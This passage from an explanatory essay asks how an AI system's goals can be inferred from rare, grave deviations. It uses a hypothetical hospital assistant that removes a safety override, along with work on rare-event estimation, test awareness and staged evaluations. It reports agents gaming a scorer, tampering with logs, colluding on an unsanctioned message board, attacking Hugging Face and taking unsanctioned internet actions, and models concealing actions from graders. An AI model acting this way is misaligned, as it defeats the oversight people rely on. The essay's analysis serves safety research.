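With a 25% error rate and all mistakes treated as equally serious, five deviations left the conditional hypothesis 4,300 to 1 behind. Under the Boltzmann model, a single 20-unit deviation puts it about 3,300 to 1 ahead, even after a 20-bit penalty for its clause, provided that the hypothesis predicts the deviation with near certainty. The behavior of a system that is careless about minor things can still be evidence of what it wants, because the model predicts carelessness only when little is at stake.

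These figures depend on what the system values under the hypothesis. Under the plain hypothesis, the assistant pursues the hospital's goals, so a disaster for the hospital is equally a disaster by the assistant's own standards. A deviation that does grave harm is therefore strong evidence against the plain hypothesis, even without giving the harm extra weight for its own sake. Whether to add that weight is a separate question.

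The weight of a deviation has to depend on the goal being tested, because the same act may tell us little about other goals. Suppose the hypothesis is that the assistant only wants to close as many tickets as possible, and removing the override neither helps nor hinders this. The two options are then equally probable under the hypothesis, so each deviation lowers its log-likelihood by one bit. For the same reason, a mistyped drug order is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant cares only about control of the servers.

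The strength of the evidence also depends on how the goal treats time. IRL models often *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.9 and removing the override leads to a loss of 20 units thirty steps later, the loss is worth only 0.85 units at the moment of choice, and the deviation counts as 1.2 bits of evidence against shared goals instead of 29. An assistant that accepts a future disaster for a present convenience may therefore have shared goals and a short horizon.

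Finally, someone has to supply the ratio between the stakes at C and the stakes in ordinary work. This ratio has a large effect on the result, though the choice of units has none, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the hospital example, the ratio was a million to one. With a 1% error rate in ordinary work, β is 4.6, and each deviation would add about 6.6 million bits to the encoding of the log under the plain hypothesis. Encoding the whole log without any hypothesis takes only a million bits.

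That number isn't credible, because it implies that an assistant with the hospital's goals would remove the override less often than once in 2 to the power of 6.6 million cases, and we can't be that sure of anything about a computer system. Long before the probability gets that small, some other explanation of the act becomes more likely than the one the formula assumes.

### Counting mistakes or counting waste

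Economists faced a similar choice when they asked how closely consumers behave as if they were maximising a utility function, which here ranks baskets of goods by how much the consumer likes them. If a shopper buys one basket when a cheaper one was on offer, economists infer that she prefers the one she bought. These inferred preferences can form a cycle, and then no utility function fits them (so long as more goods are always better). Real shoppers' choices often imply such cycles, so economists wanted to measure how serious the inconsistency was.

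Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) compare the main measures in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*. The *Houtman–Maks index*, from 1985, is the number of purchases one must discard before the rest fit some utility function. The *Afriat index* measures how far one must shrink the consumer's budgets, all by the same fraction, before the contradictions disappear, and treats that fraction as wasted money. Varian's version lets the fraction differ between purchases and then combines the results.

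Counting deviations and measuring waste can give different answers about who is more consistent. Suppose Ada and Ben each shop four times and spend 20 each time.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Ada buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 apples | 7 apples, 6 loaves |
| 1 | 2 | 10 loaves | 6 apples, 7 loaves |
| 2 | 1 | 10 apples | 7 apples, 6 loaves |
| 1 | 2 | 20 apples | 6 apples, 7 loaves |

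Ada buys apples on every trip except her second. On her first trip she could have bought ten loaves for 10 but spent 20 on ten apples. On her second she could have bought ten apples for 10 but spent 20 on ten loaves. Ben contradicts himself on every trip, but only slightly, since each time he passes up a basket that would have cost 19.

Ada is the more consistent consumer by the Houtman–Maks measure, because discarding her second trip removes her only lapse. Ben needs two discards, either both trips at the first prices or both at the second. Afriat's measure reverses the ranking, since Ada wastes 50% of a budget and Ben wastes 5%. Ben also ranks as more consistent if the fractions vary by purchase and the wasted money is added up, with Ada wasting 10 out of 80 and Ben 2. If a unit of money is worth one unit of value and β is 1, Ada's waste is about 14 bits and Ben's about 3. The Boltzmann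 model therefore penalizes mistakes by how much they waste, as Afriat's and Varian's measures do.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argues that economists should measure how much money a departure from optimal choice wastes, instead of testing whether choices are exactly optimal. Nobody maximises anything exactly, so with enough data a statistical test will always reject exact maximisation, and the result doesn't show whether the failure was trivial or gross. A shopper may buy quite different quantities from those a theory predicts and still be nearly as well off. Varian fitted a simple utility function to American consumption of durable goods, non-durable goods and services from 1947 to 1987. The function required the share spent on services to stay constant, although the data show it rising. Yet with the parameters set to the average spending shares, the implied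 waste averaged 2% of expenditure and never exceeded 7.4%. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), he applied a similar index to 38 individual consumers and found that they were also very close to optimising.

Varian wanted to excuse errors that lead to small losses. Judging errors by the size of the loss also means not excusing the error in the hospital case, where the loss is large.

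Measures of waste have a weakness too, because they can miss a real inconsistency. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the general class of utility functions, no index can both avoid sudden jumps and be zero only for consistent consumers. In their example, a shopper makes two purchases costing 12 each, and the first basket would also have cost exactly 12 at the second set of prices. The shopper has contradicted herself, so Houtman–Maks gives 1, but Afriat's waste is zero. Shifting the first basket very slightly along its budget line, in the right direction, removes the contradiction, so the count drops from 1 to 0 even though the purchases have barely changed. The choice of measure may matter less in practice. When Chen and colleagues used American supermarket data to estimate how much extra of other drinks would compensate households for a 25% cut in soda, the Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks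 measures broadly agreed, though Varian's gave tighter bounds.

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) used measures of this kind to choose the utility function itself from a family described by a few parameters. In their experiment, functions fitted by minimizing wasted money predicted people's choices better than functions fitted by minimizing the distance between predicted and actual purchases. This gives some direct support for weighting errors by how much the agent loses by them. But it concerns people choosing under ordinary conditions, and the stakes in such an experiment vary by far less than a factor of a million.

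### When a grave mistake is still a mistake

The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent knows what is at stake and can act on it. This assumption may fail particularly in high-stakes decisions, which are often rare, so the agent has had little practice, and can be harder than routine ones. A pilot with thousands of smooth landings may handle a double engine failure badly despite wanting very much to live. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the gap between the model and actual human behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that work with people. The obvious remedy is to let β vary with the situation. If β reflects effort, a sensible agent will put more effort into important decisions, and grave mistakes will be even rarer than a fixed β predicts. But if the situation is unfamiliar, β may fall sharply, which would make grave mistakes more common than a fixed β predicts.

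False beliefs are a bigger problem. An assistant that wrongly thinks the override is a fault endangering patients will remove it because it shares the hospital's goals, and the more it cares about those goals, the more reliably it will do this.

We can allow for this by giving the plain hypothesis a small probability of misjudgment that does not depend on the stakes. Suppose that probability is one in a thousand at C. Each deviation then counts against the plain hypothesis by at most about 10 bits, whether the override is worth 20 units to the hospital or a million. If the five misjudgments were independent, they would count against it by 50 bits in total, and the conditional hypothesis, with its 20-bit clause, would be favored by 30 bits, or a billion to one. But if a single false belief explains all five, the 10 bits are counted only once, and the false belief is favored over the hidden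 goal by a thousand to one. If one assistant in a hundred trained this way has the hidden goal, rather than the one in a million that 20 bits implies, the hidden goal is favored by ten to one.

High stakes make carelessness an implausible explanation of what the assistant did, so accounting for stakes improves on a model that treats every mistake alike. But stakes do not help in that last comparison, between a hidden goal and a misunderstanding, because the assistant would almost certainly act the same way under either. At most, higher stakes should make false beliefs somewhat less likely to persist where checking is easy, because a careful agent would check before doing something drastic.

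Other observations can separate the explanations. Suppose the assistant has ten options at C, nine of them wrong. If it errs only because the decision is too hard for it, it has no reason to favour one wrong option over another. The chance that it picks the removal of the override all five times is then one in 59,049, which adds about 16 bits of evidence against incapacity. If incapacity is the cause, more time to think or better tools should also reduce the errors, and the assistant should do just as badly on decisions that are equally rare and difficult but offer it no extra control.

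A false belief would lead the assistant to the same wrong option every time, so the staff can detect it by correcting it. If they explain that the override is sound and that they want it kept, an assistant that shares their goals has no reason left to remove it. Altering the log to hide a removal is also evidence against a mistake, because most false beliefs that could explain the removal give no reason to think that hiding it would help patients. A task is no harder when it is unobserved, so an assistant that removes the override only when the staff aren't watching is probably not confused about how to do its job. It might still believe, though, that it has to take charge whenever they are away.

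How a system prepares for its own mistakes is also evidence of its goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that an agent with limited abilities is less likely to choose a strategy that is highly sensitive to mistakes. An assistant that wanted the hospital to do well, and had any idea how often it made mistakes, would ask before taking a step it could not undo. If it doesn't ask, that is some evidence that it has a different goal, but also some evidence that it has no idea how often it makes mistakes.

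Varian interprets patterns in firms' errors in much the same way. If a firm's failures to maximise profit are mostly failures to do what it did later, it may have lacked the technology or not yet learned how. If most failures in a group come from one firm, that firm may not have access to the methods the others use. Under either explanation, the firm still wants profit.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

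All of these tests assume something about how goals lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. Observers see only the behaviour, p(R), and have to work out both R and p from it.

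Without assumptions about the planner, an observer cannot infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot help. The practical danger is that an AI system will act on the wrong reward function. Whatever it does on behalf of a person whose reward function it cannot identify, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

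A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, they argue, because several absurd explanations are among the simplest. One pairs the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs an agent that greedily takes the most rewarding action at each step with a reward for doing exactly what it does. In a third, the agent always takes the least rewarding action, and the reward function punishes exactly what it does. Each is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A sensible explanation of a human being, by contrast, has to specify many biases. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to state how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it is stronger for chocolate than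 for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is longer. If people or AI systems do use something like goals and planning to produce their behaviour, the shortest program that produces the same behaviour may well contain those goals. The absurd explanations, which start from the behaviour, would then have to include that program and add to it, so they would be no shorter than the sensible explanation and perhaps a few bits longer.

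This reply works less well against reversed signs. Every sensible pair of planner and reward has a counterpart with both reversed, an agent that wants the opposite but plans so badly that it behaves identically. Describing this agent takes little more than two extra minus signs. If those add two bits, a simplicity prior makes the sensible version only four times as likely. People are far more confident than that that their friends aren't trying to make themselves miserable and doing it badly.

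The hospital assistant's behavior has two less exotic explanations. Either its planner is competent and its goal has an exception at C, or it has the hospital's goal and its planner has a flaw at C. Both explanations fit every line of the log and predict the same behavior whenever C recurs, so we need not choose between them to predict what the assistant will do if nothing changes. Their predictions differ if, for instance, the staff correct the assistant's beliefs or a new version plans better. The flaw should then shrink, while the exception should stay or grow more effective. This expectation assumes that correct information helps an agent pursue its goals and that its planner works in roughly the same way from one case to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. People must share many of these assumptions,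 since they often agree about who wanted what and who made a mistake.

The Boltzmann model is one of the stronger of these assumptions. It fixes everything about the planner except β, which is why a single act can provide so much evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong for humans, whose errors are often systematic. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, the model implies that they like the result. The same inference counted against the plain hypothesis after five deviations at C, so how much it counts depends on how likely a system of this kind is to make a repeated, systematic mistake.

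### How people judge one another by grave acts

People make this inference all the time. Someone who discovers that a colleague of twenty years once embezzled money will not judge the colleague's honesty by how rarely it happened. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that we expect honest people to behave honestly almost without exception, but expect dishonest people to behave honestly too whenever it suits them. We therefore learn much more about someone's honesty from one theft than from their honest behaviour. For ability, the best performance is the informative one, because a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weak one, but a beginner never plays a brilliant game.

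John Skowronski and Donal Carlston tested the idea in the 1980s by asking people to judge others from descriptions of their actions. Participants gave more weight to bad behaviour when judging honesty, but more weight to good performance when judging intelligence. A general tendency to dwell on the negative would not produce this reversal.

A single theft can reasonably count for far more than a single honest day, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an honest bookkeeper steals on one day in 100,000 and a dishonest one on one day in 100. The dishonest bookkeeper is then a thousand times more likely to steal on a given day, so a theft provides about 10 bits of evidence of dishonesty. The honest bookkeeper is only 1% more likely to get through a day without stealing, so an honest day provides 0.014 bits of evidence of honesty. It takes nearly 700 honest days to cancel one theft, and someone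 who lets one theft outweigh two years of good conduct may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

That calculation doesn't include how much the theft hurt anyone. More harmful acts are usually stronger evidence about character, because decent people take most care where the harm would be greatest, but there are exceptions. Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier collected some in a 2015 review of research on moral judgment. In one study, people read about a man who beat up his girlfriend and a man who beat up his girlfriend's cat. They judged the attack on the woman more immoral but thought the man who attacked the cat had the worse character. This suggests that people judging character respond to what an act reveals, and not only to how much damage it does.

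These studies compare people's judgments with one another, not with the later behavior of the people being judged, so they can't establish that the weights are the right size. The weights may often be too large, because people hear more about grave acts than about the thousands of occasions on which nothing happened, and they may be slow to consider a misunderstanding when the result is terrible. Cases that differ only by luck are a cleaner test. Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same two seconds on the same road, and one of them hits a child. Both took the same risk, so it is a mistake to treat the harm as evidence that the driver who hit the child cares less about children.

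## How much can testing reveal about rare decision points?

The hospital learned of the exception only because the assistant had already removed the override five times. The staff would rather find out before they install the assistant. The simplest way is to give it ordinary hospital tasks and see what it does.

Suppose an AI system completes n tasks without removing the override. If the rate of removal is p per task, the chance of seeing no removals in n tasks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, and call this the *rule of three*. Ten thousand tasks with no removals give a limit of 3 in 10,000, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million such tasks.

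The rare condition C arises five times in a million decisions, so a test of 10,000 ordinary tasks has a 5% chance of including it. Even if a test of a million tasks found no removals, the true rate could still be as high as three per million. Each removal does a million units of harm, so at that rate the expected harm would be 3 units per task, 300 times the harm from the assistant's ordinary errors.

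Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, which is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority output. The combined failure rate is calculated to be tiny, but the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take a similarly impractical amount of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that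 if we know nothing else about a system, a period without failure gives it only about an even chance of lasting as long again, so any much greater confidence must come from what we already believed about the system.

AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a large company can afford three million trials. But the trials have to resemble the situations the model will encounter, and something has to judge each result. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000, three million trials produce 300 false alarms. If it overlooks a real removal, that trial is recorded as harmless.

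Trials can be made more realistic by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and after the release the researchers compared these counts with real use. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation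 of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

### Making the rare event common

*Importance sampling* avoids this problem by testing on a mix of situations in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the mix. Suppose half the tasks in a test are C, which makes C 100,000 times more common in the test than in the hospital. Each removal in the test then counts as one hundred-thousandth of a removal. If the assistant removes the override in 40 out of 100 test tasks, the estimated rate in real work is four per million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of tasks to get an estimate that good.

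The method can go badly wrong if the tester overlooks a condition under which the assistant removes the override. Suppose the assistant also removes it under a second condition, D, which is as common as C in real work but makes up only one in 100 million test tasks. A test of 100,000 tasks will almost certainly not include D, and the estimate will miss half of the removals. About one test in a thousand will include it, but that single task will then have a weight of 500, and the estimate will be about 5,000 removals per million instead of ten. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and treats it as the main difficulty in choosing what to sample from.

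Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such methods work on small language models with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often, given random strings of eight kinds, a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) would be a particular target. The targets had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running more than four billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced a target.

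Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the target, treating each position in the string separately. This worked best on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that made the target more likely. It could therefore also find tokens that matter only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

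Wu and Hilton also tried a method that estimates the target's probability without searching for an input that triggers it. The method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so 65,536 recordings yield about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton want more methods of this kind because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a trigger. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It's practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but easy to estimate that code's probability. The hospital assistant would present the same difficulty if it removed the override only after a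 signal that no tester could forge.

Part of their motivation is *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it thinks it is. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give anything the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how likely a catastrophe is over that distribution. Their experiments are far from this, because they used random strings as inputs and tested for a single output token, whereas removing an override takes a series of actions.

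*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and targets and examined how the estimates fail. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for the zeros, but fitting the adjustment required the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't normally have. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest targets.

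Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a one-in-a-million probability might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of success. At each step, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, and varies the copies until some get closer. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It did best on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A hospital deciding whether to install the assistant would probably prefer to penalize underestimates more, since a mistaken estimate of zero could hurt patients.

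Rare behaviour can also arise by chance, because chatbots usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With the usual randomness and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

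Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead alters the model's weights to make every route to the rare event more likely by a similar factor, so that no single sample dominates the estimate.

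Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Finding no harm when testing one version of C may therefore be weak evidence about the same decision worded differently. Their method also depends on a judge that can recognise harm, and they acknowledge that a capable misaligned system might fool the judge.

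### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

We may also be able to forecast a rare failure from cases that come close to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad output, instead of recording only whether it did. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

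Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or one in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

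The first test used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which matters because a low forecast gives developers false confidence. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low in 72% of cases.

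A second experiment is closer to the hospital case. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, answered multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The system prompts, which tell a model what role to play, varied between trials. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test set had pushed that probability above one half. A developer most needs a forecast in those cases, because the test has not yet shown the model choosing badly.

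Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and they assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. For the hospital assistant, it also matters how abruptly the exception begins. If the assistant is slightly more inclined to touch the override whenever supervision is thin, a few thousand tasks may reveal the trend. But if it has no such inclination until nobody is watching, the ten riskiest tasks in the sample will look like all the others, and the forecast will be that the assistant is safe. Xu and Rivera cited neural networks' bias towards gradual changes, which is some reason to expect a trend, but not one to rely on.

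*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the trend more dependable. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small part and a large part, and trains agents so that one can forecast the worst result in the large part from the small part. But a random split puts the same kinds of situation in both parts, so an agent could become very predictable in those situations and still behave unexpectedly at a decision that neither part contained.

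### Staging the decision

If testers can guess what C is, they can stage it. They present the assistant with the override, give it no sign that anyone is watching, and see what it does. If 300 stagings produce no removals, the rule of three puts the rate of removal at C below about 1%. Since C makes up five in a million tasks, the overall rate is below about five in 100 million. Establishing the same limit through ordinary tasks would take 60 million of them, or sixty years of the hospital's work.

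Testers who can't guess the condition can search for it, for instance by having a program adjust the prompt until the system misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter in practice. A search can also miss behaviour that matters because it varies the wrong things or stops too early.

A more basic problem is that a system may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

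Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In alignment tests, the model's written reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Graders were also more likely in these tests than in simulated conversations to judge that such thoughts had affected the model's behaviour.

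A clean result can be nearly worthless if the assistant recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that under the conditional hypothesis, the assistant removes the override at C 99% of the time when it doesn't realise it is in a test. When it does realise, it behaves like an assistant with the hospital's goals. If it never recognises tests, one clean staging provides 6.6 bits of evidence for the plain hypothesis. If it recognises 99% of them, each clean staging provides 0.014 bits, and the staff would learn less from 300 of them (4.3 bits) than from one test it couldn't recognise. In Friedman and Duede's terms, a test that the assistant recognises is not severe, because the assistant would pass it under either hypothesis.

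Williams and colleagues' simulations, which start from real conversations, were much harder to recognise as tests. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the simulations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real use. But a random sample of real conversations seldom contains the rare decision, so testers would have to edit some conversations to include it without making the edits obvious.

This gets harder when the system acts in the world. Testers can't run an unreleased model on live computers, so another model has to simulate the computers' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. With only a basic simulator, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code and past responses from real tools, the figure rose to 49.5%,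 almost the 50% expected from guessing. They add that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. This would happen, for example, if the new model removed an override that no earlier model had touched.

A test may not present the real decision, even to a system that doesn't recognise it as a test. A staged override might control only a test server, and a system whose goal is to control the hospital would gain little by using it. Good behaviour in that test would be weak evidence of how the system would act if it could use the real override. Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead, because a system that treats the situation as fictional may do things it would not do to real people.

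### Good averages and rare severe acts

AI developers now report the combination that the hospital example describes. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's assessment of a model it announced in April 2026, credits the model with "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment". It also reports that on the rare occasions when the model fails or acts strangely, some of its actions are very concerning. These usually involved reckless measures to finish a difficult task a user had set.

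*Section 4a*, a summary of the card's chapter on alignment, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". In the card, Anthropic also judges that the model probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any of its earlier releases. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. According to Anthropic's separate risk report, people also use Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

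The average failure rate can improve while the risk grows. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview failed a test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is about a tenfold improvement on Opus 4.6. But if each failure now does ten times as much damage, or if people give the model ten times as many risky tasks, the expected harm is about the same as before, and if both are true, it is about ten times greater.

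Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the worst incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, and that the model was not pursuing a hidden goal. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all of them involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic does not claim, however, that reckless and deceptive behaviour has disappeared from the final version. If Anthropic is right, the model could behave this way without an exception like the hospital assistant's. "It wants to complete the user's task" and "it wants to complete the user's task within the limits the user would set" predict the same behaviour until a limit gets in the way. A tester would therefore look for tasks that are very hard to finish legitimately.

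Anthropic's later models raise the question of whether such a system misunderstands its limits. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes occasional reckless or destructive acts in pursuit of users' goals, and reports that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it knows at the time that these acts are transgressive. This counts against the idea that the model simply hasn't noticed a limit, though it might still believe that the user would approve. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on an automated behaviour audit, and that rare cases of misconduct turned up only when the company monitored its own internal use of the model.

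OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw it fail in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour.

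A rare failure is also more likely to occur during a longer task. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 steps, it will do so in about one in 10,000 ten-step tasks, but in almost one in ten tasks of 10,000 steps, even though it is no worse at any single step.

A British case shows how common an act can be in one setting even if it is very rare elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents in its cyber security tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, Scientific American reports, so they had not escaped. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

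Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The 19 actions are a worse basis for a rate, because several came from the same run and probably had a common cause. The rate also differed greatly between models. The runs involved seven models, but Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and 17 of the actions. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters against cyber misuse AISI had switched off. If the models had equal shares of the 122 runs, about 17 each, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in more than half of its runs.

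These figures come from hard hacking challenges, which are nothing like most of the work people give Mythos 5, so they don't show how often it would do this in an office. It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people, according to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes. If Mythos 5 thought its actions were part of the exercise, it didn't believe it was harming anyone, and the episode is weaker evidence of whether it would knowingly do so. It would still be dangerous, because a system that mistakes reality for a test can do as much damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

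### What were the agents in the Hugging Face attack after?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking challenges called ExploitGym. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tries to establish what the agents were doing and why. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written.

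About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had been sharing an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The attack alone is compatible with several goals. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to the challenges, to get a high score by any means, to solve the challenges as their designers intended, or to gain control of other people's computers for its own sake. The investigators could tell these goals apart better than an outside observer could because they had the agents' reasoning and messages.

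They think the agents mainly wanted to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. This counts against the theory that the agents were after the answers, since an agent with the answers wouldn't need to know much about the scorer. It also fits how the agents spent their time. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any of the challenges. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that wanted to solve the challenges properly would have had no reason to do this.

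A reader of another investigator's personal account, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested a simpler explanation. In this view, the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This fits the evidence only if "completing the task" means getting the scorer to mark it as complete, which is the same as wanting a high score. If the agents had wanted control for its own sake, they would probably also have sought access that didn't help their scores. The motive the investigators describe gives little support to that theory, although it can't show what the agents would have done with other opportunities.

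Seven hundred agents that read the same message board provide less evidence than 700 independent observations would. Similarly, five removals of the override that stem from one false belief count only once. The agents that did not join in may tell us more. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a case in which one agent worked out what another was doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. Whatever led the others to join in did not lead every agent that came across the plan to do the same.

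The agents' own words may be unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Every calculation of description length assumes the log is accurate, so a goal hypothesis that fits a false entry gets credit for predicting something that never happened. IST also describes a training episode in which a version of Mythos Preview considered internally how to hide its actions from a grader but did not mention this in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to obscure their intentions. The investigators' access was also limited. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, but some readers criticised the terms of the access.

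Even if the agents did want a high score, it isn't clear what they would do in a hospital, where there is no scorer. They might seek the approval of whoever checks the work, or a green light on a monitoring screen. In most routine tasks, the easiest way to get either is to do the job well, so their logs would differ from those of an assistant with the hospital's goals only when cheating was easier.

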